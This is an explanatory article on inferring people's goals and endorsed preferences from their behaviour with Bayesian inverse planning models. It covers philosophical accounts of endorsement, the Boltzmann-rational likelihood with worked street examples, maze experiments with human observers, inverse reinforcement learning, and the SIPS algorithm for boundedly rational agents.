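# Inferring a person's endorsed goals from observed behaviour with inverse planning models

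## What an endorsed goal is, and what an observer can see

Inverse planning is a method for inferring a person's goals or beliefs from their actions, using a model of how the person plans. People do something like it when they guess where a stranger on the street is going. Economists, cognitive scientists and engineers who build recommendation systems have tried to make such inferences precise, because they want to learn what people value and often have little evidence besides people's choices.

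*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes Alice, who is looking for something to eat on a grid of streets. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe, comes to a donut shop on the way and eats there. An observer has to work out what she wanted and whether she needed help, perhaps by suggesting another street or speaking to her at the shop door.

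Another branch of the same donut shop stood slightly nearer to Alice's starting point, so she walked further than she needed to for a donut. She also stopped before reaching the cafe, so neither a desire for a donut nor a desire to go to the cafe explains the walk by itself.

### The parts of the problem

A state is how things are at a given moment, including where Alice is and which shops are open. An action is what she does next, such as taking a step along a street or through a door. A goal is a state she is trying to bring about, such as sitting in the cafe with a plate of food.

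A goal doesn't specify how much she values reaching it. The models represent this with a reward function (Evans and colleagues call it a "utility function"), which gives each state or action a number for how much she values it. If the cafe meal gets 10, the donut 6 and every step a small negative number, we can work out things that the goal alone doesn't determine, such as whether the cafe would still be worth the trip if it were a mile further away.

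A policy is a rule that specifies what Alice does in each state, or how likely she is to take each action there. It covers streets she never walks down, so an observer never sees all of it. From one trip to lunch, an observer sees one action in each of a few states.

The planner is the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into a policy. Beth, another walker in the same study, has a reward function similar to Alice's. Beth foresees that she would give in if she passed the donut shop, so she takes a longer route around it and reaches the cafe. She and Alice eat different lunches because their planners differ.

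Bayes' rule lets the observer run all this backwards. The observer starts with several hypotheses about Alice, each of them a reward function paired with a planner (and, in fuller versions, with beliefs about which shops are open). Each hypothesis gets a prior, its probability before the walk. Its likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the walk:

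P(hypothesis | actions) ∝ P(actions | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

An observer can draw opposite conclusions about what Alice likes from the same walk, depending on the planner they assume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer gives even odds to two hypotheses, that Alice values the cafe more and that she values the donut more. She passes the nearer donut shop and walks on towards the cafe. If a cafe-lover would do that with probability 0.6 and a donut-lover with probability 0.2, the posterior for the cafe rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Then she goes into the second donut shop. A donut-lover who had come this far would do so with probability 0.9. For a cafe-lover, the probability might be 0.05 if the observer assumes a planner that errs only by rare accident, and the posterior for the cafe then drops to about 0.14. If the observer assumes a planner open to temptation, the probability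 might be 0.5, and the posterior drops only to about 0.63.

Human observers' explanations depend just as much on what they already know or assume. Evans and colleagues showed one group the walk after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe, and told them that the walker knew the area. This group rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another 31 people saw a version of the walk without the earlier episodes, weren't told that the walker knew the area, and wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs (the walker did not know that the nearer branch was open) and a simple preference for the second branch more often than temptation.

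The model's explanations largely matched those of the human judges. This is encouraging, but nobody could check whether the judges were right, because Alice is a figure on a grid and has no real opinions about her lunch. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human guesses among the priorities for later work.

### What "endorsed" could mean

An endorsed goal is one a person approves of having on reflection, while a momentary choice is something she picked at the time, whether or not she approves of it. Even if the observer is right that Alice valued the cafe meal more, this only suggests that the cafe was her endorsed goal and the donut a momentary choice. If she smelled a fresh batch and learned that the donuts were unusually good that day, she may endorse going in. Even without such complications, philosophers and economists have understood "on reflection" in at least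 four ways.

The best-known account is Harry Frankfurt's, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in the collection *Free Will*. People want things, such as donuts, and they also have wants about their wants. Frankfurt calls such a want a "second-order volition" when the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Merely wanting to have the desire is not enough. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel the craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients better, but does not want to take it. On Frankfurt's account, Alice endorses the cafe if she wants her desire for the cafe to be the one she acts on.

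Frankfurt compares three addicts. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires prevails. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. An observer with only a record of their drug-taking could not tell them apart, just as an observer who sees only Alice at the donut counter could not tell which of the three she resembles. The unwilling addict's struggles might leave other evidence, if the observer knew to look for it.

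Frankfurt does not claim that second-order volitions are wise. A person may form them capriciously, and can be as conflicted or self-deceived about them as about any other desire. Watson objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, with no special authority unless the person identifies with it in turn. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask, but on Watson's view the authority then comes from identifying with the desire rather than from its rank. Watson prefers to distinguish wanting a thing from valuing it. He also points out that conditioning could implant the higher desires too, as in *Brave New World*. An observer could correctly infer that Alice wants to be someone who walks past donut shops and still not know why that desire should outrank her desire for a donut.

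The usual test in welfare economics is whether a preference is informed. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences, which people show in what they choose and say, from informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A is the best, so Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi extends the idea to an addict who decides, after thinking carefully about the facts, that he would be better off without the drug. That judgment is his informed preference even if he seldom resists the urge, and his willingness to seek medical help is a sign that he means it.

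Ron lacks one fact, and it is easy to say what he would want if he had it. Alice probably knows all she needs to know about donuts, so what she would ideally want depends on the other conditions that theorists attach to the ideal, such as rational reflection, freedom from pressure and enough time. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that those conditions are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so an observer who asks what Alice would want when calm has already assumed that her calm preferences are the ones that count. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel rejects the fully informed standard outright as unworkable. Harsanyi defends it but grants that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can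 observe directly.

Beth's detour suggests a definition that relies less on hypothetical people. On this definition, an endorsed goal is one that a person chooses in advance, while the temptation is still some way off. This is attractive because advance choices are behaviour. An observer can watch Beth take the long way round, but still has to work out why she took it. When Evans and colleagues showed people a version of Beth's walk with a closed noodle shop on the map, one participant wrote that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it shut and settled for the cafe. It is also not obvious that an earlier self should overrule a later one, since the later self at least knows how hungry she is.

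On the remaining reading, an endorsed goal is one the person approves of in hindsight. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, examines this reading in connection with nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forbidding any option. He and Richard Thaler hold that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgment, and he asks whether that means their judgment before or after the nudge. In his example, Mary prefers a cheap, basic health plan if she is automatically enrolled in it, and has no interest in switching, but she prefers an expensive, comprehensive plan if that is the default. Her judgment in hindsight would count against a plan she came to dislike, but it gives no basis for choosing between two plans she would be equally happy to have.

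The readings give different answers in Sunstein's case of Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while he drives. A set of vivid warnings gets him to stop, and afterwards he is glad and cannot imagine why anyone would do it. His endorsed goal is to keep talking if we go by his advance choice, but to stop if we go by hindsight. The answer to Frankfurt's question probably reverses after the warnings, since nothing suggests that Jonathan was at odds with his desire to talk before them. What he would want if fully informed depends on whether the warnings taught him something about the danger or only frightened him. An assistant told to serve Jonathan's endorsed goal could not do so until someone had chosen a reading and, for Frankfurt's, a time to ask.

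### From the walk to an intervention

Now put an assistant in the scene, a friend or a phone app, that could have sent Alice down another street. Three inferences must each hold before it may act:

- from her actions to a goal: she was making for the cafe;
- from the goal to its endorsement: the cafe is what she approves of wanting, on some stated reading of "approves";
- from endorsement to permission: her approval makes it acceptable to interfere, by this means and at this moment.

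An observer can roughly test a claim about Alice's goal by using it to predict her next walk, but cannot test in the same way whether she endorses that goal. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both how rational a person is and what they prefer. The observer must also make a normative assumption about what counts as the person's real reward or as a mistake. Watching Alice for a year would improve predictions of her lunches but would not supply that assumption.

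General facts about people help a little. Sunstein asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. He calls the test preliminary, and his question began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which may well have raised the figure. The result is still a reason to give temptation a substantial prior probability when a stranger walks into a donut shop, but it doesn't show whether this particular stranger has trouble resisting donuts.

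An observer who is 90 percent sure that Alice was heading for the cafe, and 70 percent sure that she endorses that goal if she has it, should be only 63 percent sure that she has the goal and endorses it (0.9 × 0.7).

Being more confident about Alice's goals does not settle whether an app has permission to steer her toward them. She might sincerely want to choose the cafe and still resent an app that reroutes her without telling her. Franklin and colleagues stress that people have preferences about how their preferences form. A good result does not always excuse the method. They also warn that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, as when Alice mildly wishes she ate fewer donuts but badly wants this one.

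Sunstein likens a good nudge to a GPS device, which lets the driver choose the destination and only suggests a better route. He accepts that nudging is still paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choice for that person's own good, even when it is constrained by the test of people's own judgment. The comparison makes an assistant that relies on inverse planning look better than it is, because a driver tells the GPS the destination, while Alice's assistant would have to infer her destination from a walk that ended somewhere else.

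## Inferring a goal from a sequence of actions

The observer who watched Alice needed to know how likely a cafe-lover was to walk past the nearer donut shop, and used an invented figure of 0.6. Inverse planning computes such figures from a map, the effort each action takes, and an assumption about how reliably people choose the easier way to get what they want. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) sets out a procedure for this and compares its results with human judgments. *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker's 2012 doctoral thesis, gives the formulas in full.

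### The procedure

The observer starts by listing the goals the person might have and giving each a prior, P(g). If nothing favours one goal over another, each goal gets the same prior.

Next comes C(s, g), the cost of reaching each goal g from each state s. On a map this is the length of the shortest route. In larger problems a computer can find it by value iteration, which means giving every state a provisional cost, recalculating each one from the states next to it, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. The value of taking action a in state s is then

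Q(s, a, g) = −[c(a) + C(s′, g)]

where c(a) is the cost of the action itself and s′ is the state it leads to. The minus sign turns costs into values, so the best action has the highest Q. Each goal needs its own set of Q values, since a step towards the cafe may be a step away from the donut shop.

People don't always take the best action. The procedure assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

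P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b, g))

The sum runs over every action b available to the person in that state, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

The observer looks up this probability for each action the person actually took and multiplies the results to get the likelihood of the whole sequence:

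P(actions | g) = P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(g | actions) = P(actions | g) P(g) / Σ_h P(actions | h) P(h)

The sum runs over every goal h on the list. The observer can also use the posterior to predict what the person will do next. For each possible action, the observer averages its probability under every goal, weighting each goal by its posterior probability.

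### Two shops on one street

Alice stands on a straight street, five steps from a cafe at the north end and five from a donut shop at the south end. She can only move north or south, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The observer considers the two goals equally likely.

If she wants the cafe, a step north costs 1 and leaves 4 to go, for a total of 5. A step south costs 1 and leaves 6 to go, for a total of 7, because she has wasted a step and must spend another one undoing it. This difference of 2 is the same anywhere between the two ends, so

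P(north | cafe) = exp(−5β) / [exp(−5β) + exp(−7β)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−2β)]

With β = 1, the probability of a step north is 0.881 if Alice wants the cafe and 0.119 if she wants the donut shop. The ratio is exp(2β), or about 7.4, so each step north multiplies the odds that she wants the cafe by 7.4, and each step south divides them by the same factor. The table gives the posterior probability that Alice wants the cafe.

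| Observed steps | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One north | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Two north | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| Two north, then one south | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The step back exactly cancels one of the steps north. On this street, only the number of steps in each direction matters, not their order. If Alice walked four steps north and then three back, most people watching would suspect she had changed her mind. The calculation still gives the cafe a probability of 0.881, because it allows her only one goal and treats every step away from it as an error.

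The example simplifies Baker's formulas by using the cost of a faultless journey. Baker uses the expected cost for a person who keeps making errors at the same rate. On a long street with β = 1, using Baker's expected cost raises the probability of a step in the right direction from 0.881 to about 0.917, because a wrong step adds more to the cost when the person is likely to take further wrong steps while undoing it.

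### What β assumes about a person

At β = 0, a person chooses at random, and the observer learns nothing about their goal from watching them. As β grows, the person keeps more strictly to the most efficient route to their goal, until a single step off that route practically rules the goal out. At intermediate values, the person makes small mistakes more often than large ones, which is plausible for many everyday errors, such as taking a slightly longer street.

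β and the costs affect the answer only through their product. If each step cost 2 instead of 1, β = 0.5 would give the results that β = 1 gives in the table. An observer who estimates someone's β from a walk therefore can't reuse it to interpret their choice of pension without knowing how the two sets of costs compare.

A β that is too high makes the observer overconfident. Suppose Alice's true β is 0.5 but the observer assumes it is 2. If both destinations were equally likely at the start, then after one step north the observer is 98.2 percent sure that she is going to the cafe, when the correct probability is 73.1 percent. After three steps north, the observer puts the odds at about 160,000 to 1, when they are really about 20 to 1. An assistant told to act once it was 95 percent sure would act after the first step, but with the right β it would wait for the third. A β that is too low makes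 the observer underconfident, so the assistant waits longer than it needs to.

The formula also assumes that errors in different actions are independent. If Alice is absorbed in a phone call, she might walk five steps the wrong way before noticing. She has made one mistake, but with β = 1 the observer counts five pieces of evidence and reaches odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong shop. Lowering β to 0.2 would make those five steps count as one, but it would also discard most of the evidence from people who were paying attention.

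In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of β as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They say that, strictly, the probabilities should depend on β, but they treat it as a known constant for simplicity. An observer who isn't sure of β can put a prior on it as well. Suppose the observer thinks 0.5 and 2 equally likely and sees Alice take two steps north and one south. The probability that β = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.92, because a walker with β = 2 would rarely turn round, and the posterior for the cafe is 0.75. Putting a prior on β is sensible, but it only protects against errors that some value of β can describe. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour very complex, so an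 observer should expect some error in any simple planner.

### Experiments with human observers

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze, 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The experimenters told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. The animation paused partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it. The maze always contained a wall, which was either solid or had a gap in the middle. The 99 displays differed in the type of wall, the position of C, the dot's path and when the animation paused.

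The researchers compared the ratings with four models. In the fixed-goal model, as in the street example, the dot had one goal throughout, and any move that didn't fit it was an error. In the changing-goal model, the dot had a small probability, γ, of choosing its goal again after each step. In the subgoal model, the dot could deliberately pass through another square on the way to its final goal. The fourth model was a simple heuristic that used only the latest move.

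The choice of model can reverse the conclusion. On the street, with β = 1, suppose there is a 0.25 probability after each step that Alice chooses again between the two shops (she may choose the same one). After two steps north and one south, the probability that she is now heading for the cafe is 0.43, compared with 0.881 in the fixed-goal model. The latest step counts for more because her earlier steps may belong to a goal she has since dropped.

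For each model, the researchers repeatedly fitted the parameters to part of the data and measured the correlation with the rest. The average correlations were:

| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

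In the first experiment, the simple heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goal model, because the latest move usually pointed to the same goal as the whole path. The two differed on trials involving the gap in the wall. If a dot went around the wall when it could have gone through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves suited both goals equally, because a dot heading for B would have gone through. The heuristic can't capture this because it uses only the latest move, and the dot had passed up the gap some moves earlier. When the same dot then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

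In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they give one final goal for the entire path, while people's answers varied depending on the point they were judging.

The third experiment tested subgoals. Its 23 participants watched up to four complete journeys by the same dot and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the dot had repeatedly detoured through the same square, people expected it to do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a temporary change of goal, so it predicted more changes at random.

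The fitted values of β show that it can easily make up for something missing from the model. On the same data from the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as erratic movement, which requires a lower β. In the second experiment, the best value for the changing-goal model fell to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed, because they told these participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. A low β can therefore mean that the person is careless, that the list of goals is too simple, or that the observer has heard something that lowered their expectations.

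These correlations are impressive for such simple models, and they are good evidence about how people interpret movement in a maze. But the dots, like Alice, had no real goals to check the answers against, so the experiments don't show that either the people or the models would correctly infer a real walker's goal.

Baker makes this distinction explicit in his thesis. His theory assumes only that people expect others to plan rationally in certain situations, not that people always do so, and he says that the match between expected and actual behaviour still needs testing. He also cites work by Saxe showing that people tend to credit others with more rationality than they have. A model that copied human observers perfectly would copy that mistake too. To test goal recovery, researchers need a record of what the walkers were trying to do. They could, for example, give each walker a destination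 and hide it from the observer, but the destination would be assigned, so success would provide little evidence about which goals people endorse.

### Where the method came from

The basic idea came before the mathematical models. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we predict people's behaviour by assuming they will pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues found that infants between six and twelve months old expected even simple moving shapes to take an efficient path to a goal when the obstacles changed. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) turned this expectation into a probabilistic model. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) tested several versions of the model in two experiments, before the larger study of 2009.

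Computer scientists had been working on related problems, which they called plan recognition. Their programs from the 1970s and 1980s matched what someone did against stored scripts or logical descriptions of plans. According to Baker, these programs handled uncertainty poorly. Later ones used probabilities, but their designers either set the probability of each action in advance or estimated it from past behaviour, which works only while the situation stays the same. If the council closes the street to the cafe, a record of Alice's usual route is of little use, but a planner can compute what someone who wants the cafe would do instead.

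Ramírez and Geffner brought planning into plan recognition at about the same time as Baker and colleagues' study. For each candidate goal, their 2010 probabilistic method uses an ordinary planning program to find the lowest-cost plan that fits the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. A goal becomes more probable if the observed actions are a low-cost way to reach it, and less probable if they are a detour. As in the street example, the evidence comes from a difference in cost, but the observer doesn't need to compute the cost from every state.

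Inverse reinforcement learning is more closely related to Baker's models, but it infers a whole reward function from behaviour, while a goal in those models is a single place to reach. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they described the set of all reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't single out one reward function (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

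Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding rules for preferring some reward functions to others. Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a posterior over reward functions, using the same Boltzmann likelihood as above. In one of their examples, a person keeps returning to a state from which they may move at random to either of two others. A high reward on any of the three states would explain this, and the posterior can include all three explanations. The prior can also express what kind of reward the observer expects. When the person is trying to reach a destination, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours reward functions with little reward in most states and a lot in a few. Such a reward function is close to a goal.

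They also ran a recovery test, which the maze experiments lacked. They generated random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, gave simulated agents known rewards, and tried to recover those rewards from the agents' behaviour. Their method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's. However, the agents' rewards were easy to infer, because one agent had learned a policy close to the best one and the other planned only slightly less far ahead than it should have. The method also assumes that a person's policy stays the same over time, so it doesn't cover anyone who changes their mind or gets hungrier as they walk.

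In their work on driving and navigation, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assigned probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. Suppose three equally long routes lead to work. One turns left at the first junction, and the other two turn right and separate later. If a driver is equally likely to take either turn at each junction, the left-hand route has a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. If the probability depends on the length of the whole route, each gets a third. An observer who uses step-by-step probabilities could therefore mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference.

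### How the list of goals limits the answer

Dividing by the sum over listed goals makes their probabilities add up to one, whether or not the right goal is among them. Suppose Alice goes out to post a letter in a mailbox three steps north of where she started. If only the cafe and the donut shop are on the list and β = 1, the observer is 99.8 percent sure she is going to the cafe by the time she reaches the mailbox. When she walks back to her starting point, the posterior probability of the cafe returns to exactly one half, so the observer has concluded nothing from watching her complete the errand.

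Adding the mailbox to the list would have helped from the beginning. If all three goals have the same prior, the posterior for the cafe after one step north is 0.47 instead of 0.88, because that step is just as likely if Alice is going to the mailbox. An observer who can't think of every errand can add a "somewhere else" option and assume that, under it, each step is equally likely to go in either direction. With equal priors, this option has a posterior of 0.87 after the full trip to the mailbox and back. The observer still doesn't know where Alice went, but has good reason to doubt that her goal was on the original list.

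Baker and colleagues solved a separate planning problem for every goal under consideration. This was feasible in their mazes, but Baker notes that realistic settings will need approximations. A model that includes every possible goal can also overfit, because a long enough sequence of subgoals will fit any path perfectly, including one full of accidents.

The subgoal model guards against this by giving each possible subgoal a low prior probability. In the third experiment the maze had 136 squares, and the model fitted best when the prior probability of having a subgoal was 0.6. Divided evenly among all the squares, including those taken up by walls, this gives each one a prior of about 0.0044, against 0.4 for having no subgoal. A detour through a given square therefore had to be about 90 times more likely with a subgoal there than with no subgoal before the subgoal became the better explanation.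 One small detour will rarely be enough, but several journeys through the same square can be. Someone who often goes three blocks out of their way to pass the same corner, whether coming from work or from the doctor, probably has business there.

Many desires have more structure than a series of places. In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) represented such desires by joining simple goals with And, Or and Then. For example, a person may want either coffee and milk, in either order, or tea, and then a scone. They can satisfy this desire in three ways, which the researchers call intentions: coffee, milk, scone; milk, coffee, scone; or tea, scone.

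To get the likelihood of a desire D, the observer adds up the contributions of all the intentions I that would satisfy it:

P(actions | D) = Σ_I P(actions | I) P(I | D)

People are more likely to choose intentions with a higher utility, which is the reward minus a penalty for the trip, and the probabilities again follow the Boltzmann rule. The prior favours shorter expressions, so a complicated desire has to explain the behaviour better than a simple one to be judged equally likely.

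Someone who visits A and then C might want "A and C" in either order, or "A then C". The two descriptions are equally long, and both fit the trip. If both orders take the same effort, someone who wants "A and C" would visit A first only half the time, while someone who wants "A then C" would always do so. Leaving other errors aside, one trip therefore favours "A then C" by two to one, and the same trip on a second day makes it four to one. The 33 participants in the study's online experiment also favoured the ordered desire after one trip, and more strongly after two.

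Across 19 displays, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with participants' ratings. A version based only on whether a desire fitted the trip and how simple the desire was had a correlation of 0.80. This supports the idea that people consider what else someone with a given desire might have done. However, participants rated only the three desires that the model had ranked highest for each display, so they could not propose one it had missed.

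A written description can supply some of the map and the rules. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, GPT-3.5, to translate short accounts of an obstacle course into code, and a Bayesian inverse planner to infer the player's goal. This combination matched human judgments better than language models of the time did alone, including the larger GPT-4. The observer still had a list of possible goals, because each account named the trophies that the player might be trying to reach.

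Even a longer list doesn't explain Alice's original walk to the second donut shop. "Donut then cafe" predicts that she would go on to the cafe after eating. "Donut or cafe" allows her to stop at the donut shop, but then she should have gone to the nearer branch. To explain why she didn't, the observer has to consider what she knew about the nearer branch and how she came to change course, as well as what she wanted.

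## Allowing for poor planning, mistakes and false beliefs

If Alice passes one donut shop and goes into another, a model that assumes she has one goal and makes some random missteps can't easily explain her behaviour. People also forget things, fail to look ahead and act on false beliefs. An observer who can't represent those errors will tend to conclude that the person wanted something else.

### Why random missteps are a poor model of bad planning

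Suppose Alice is again on the straight street, five steps south of the cafe. The cafe takes only cash, she has none, and the nearest cash machine is two steps further south. A bookshop next door to the cafe takes cards. Alice walks three steps north, stops, turns round and heads back towards the machine.

Most people watching would guess that she wants the cafe and forgot the cash. The Boltzmann calculation is slow to reach that conclusion. With β = 1, each step north is 7.4 times as likely if she wants the bookshop, because someone who wants the cafe should go south first. After three steps, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of the bookshop, and each step back divides them by only 7.4.

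Now suppose the observer's model of Alice includes forgetting. In this example, which uses invented numbers, if she wants the cafe, she has a 0.3 chance of setting off without thinking about cash. A "cash only" sign comes into view after three steps, and if she has forgotten, she has a 0.5 chance of noticing it before each later step. The table shows the posterior probability that she wants the cafe, starting from a prior probability of 0.5.

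| Observed steps | Random missteps only | Forgetting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Three north | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| Three north, one south | 0.018 | 0.56 |
| Three north, two south | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Forgetting is a single event with probability 0.3, and it explains all three steps north. Without it, the three steps have to be three separate errors, each with probability 0.119.

Irreversible mistakes cause worse problems. Suppose Alice wants lunch at a cafe and spends her last coins on the bus there, but the cafe has no cash machine nearby. Once she has paid the fare she can't buy lunch, so the model treats her goal as unreachable. It therefore gives zero probability to her taking the bus if she wants lunch at the cafe, and when she does take it, the model rules out her actual goal.

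Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built puzzles in which a player plans badly and fails to reach its goal. In Doors, Keys & Gems, a player walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. One player who wants the blue gem ignores two keys, uses its only key on the first door in the way, and then can go no further. Even then, a Boltzmann-rational model rated the red gem most likely. The researchers also tested an adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares the costs of plans and assumes that every goal remains reachable. It had earlier ruled out the red gem, but after the failure it rated all three gems equally likely.

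### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a person who plans a little, acts on the plan, and then plans again. Each round of planning has a search budget, η, the largest number of states the person will consider before acting. The model draws η at random from a negative binomial distribution. In most of the tests, the average is 38 states, and very long searches are rare.

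The person then searches for a route with a randomised version of A\*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state s, the algorithm adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, h(s, g):

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Ordinary A\* always continues from the state with the lowest total, f(s, g). The randomised version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), so it usually continues from a promising state but sometimes from a less promising one. A larger γ makes the search more random.

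When the budget runs out, the search returns a route to the last state it picked, even if that state isn't the goal. The person follows this partial plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then draws a new budget and searches again. The estimate h determines what kind of shortsightedness the model can produce. If h measures distance through the maze as though the doors were open, a short search will often lead straight to a locked door.

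The observer has to infer the goal from the actions, allowing for every plan the person might have made along the way. There are far too many possible plans to sum over exactly, so Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) approximates the answer with at most a few hundred guesses, called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a plan for reaching it.

In Alice's case, one particle might pair the cafe with a plan to fetch cash first, another the cafe with a plan to walk three steps towards it, and a third the bookshop with a longer walk north. After Alice's first step north, the first particle has predicted the wrong square and loses nearly all its weight. (In the experiments, SIPS allowed for an error in the observed position with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a prediction one square out counts about 3,000 times less than a correct one.) The other two particles fit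 equally well for three steps. Then the short plan for the cafe runs out, and SIPS searches again from that point. If the search finds the cash machine this time, as it may, the cafe particle predicts that Alice will turn round, while the bookshop particle predicts another step north.

When a few particles hold most of the weight, SIPS copies them and discards the weakest. This saves computation but can delete the right goal. An optional step called rejuvenation either proposes goals near the person's latest position or replaces part of a particle's plan, starting from about where the plan stopped matching the person's path. SIPS extends a plan only when the plan runs out, so unlike the models in the earlier maze experiments, it never has to work out the best action in every state for every goal.

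### How well it recovers goals

Eight people judged the player's goal every six steps in ten sequences from Doors, Keys & Gems. Six of the sequences involved poor plans or outright failure. The average human judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann-rational baseline. The baseline received all the sequences in advance, so it could concentrate its calculations on the states that would come up. Without this advance access, its calculations did not converge, and it rated every gem equally likely throughout. Eight observers are very few, and the researchers designed the sequences to illustrate the errors that SIPS can represent, so the size of the gap may not generalise to ordinary behaviour.

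Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method gave the true goal the highest probability. They used Doors, Keys & Gems and three other domains: delivering a passenger by taxi, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking a set of computer servers. The table shows the results after three quarters of each sequence.

| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline given the sequences |
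|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

By this point the baseline with advance access beat SIPS in every domain, and in Taxi even the ordinary baseline did. After only a quarter of each sequence, though, SIPS was the most accurate in every domain except Intrusion Detection. SIPS also gave the true goal a higher average probability in most cases. In Block Words, for example, that probability was 0.90 after three quarters of the sequence, against 0.45 for the baseline with advance access.

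SIPS was much faster than the ordinary baseline in the larger domains. In Doors, Keys & Gems it took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, against 154 seconds for the baseline. The two programs ran on different computers, but SIPS also examined far fewer states, about 2,100 against 250,000. In Taxi, the baseline was about 16 times faster than SIPS, because Taxi has only 125 states and the whole problem is easy to solve in advance.

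Some of these sequences were optimal, but the rest favoured SIPS because they came from the same planning model it assumes, with the same settings. The researchers therefore also tested it on 30 sequences from each of five human players. After three quarters of the sequence, SIPS ranked the right goal first 79 percent of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73 percent in Block Words, where guessing would have been right 33 and 20 percent of the time, respectively. This is encouraging because the players, unlike the dots in the maze experiments, had actual goals to compare with the answers, though only the goals of a puzzle.

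In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.53 for simulated players who gave up searching much sooner than it assumed, and rose to 0.90 for players with a better sense of distance than it assumed. A wrong model of planning does less harm when the person plans well, because their actions are then better evidence of their goal.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

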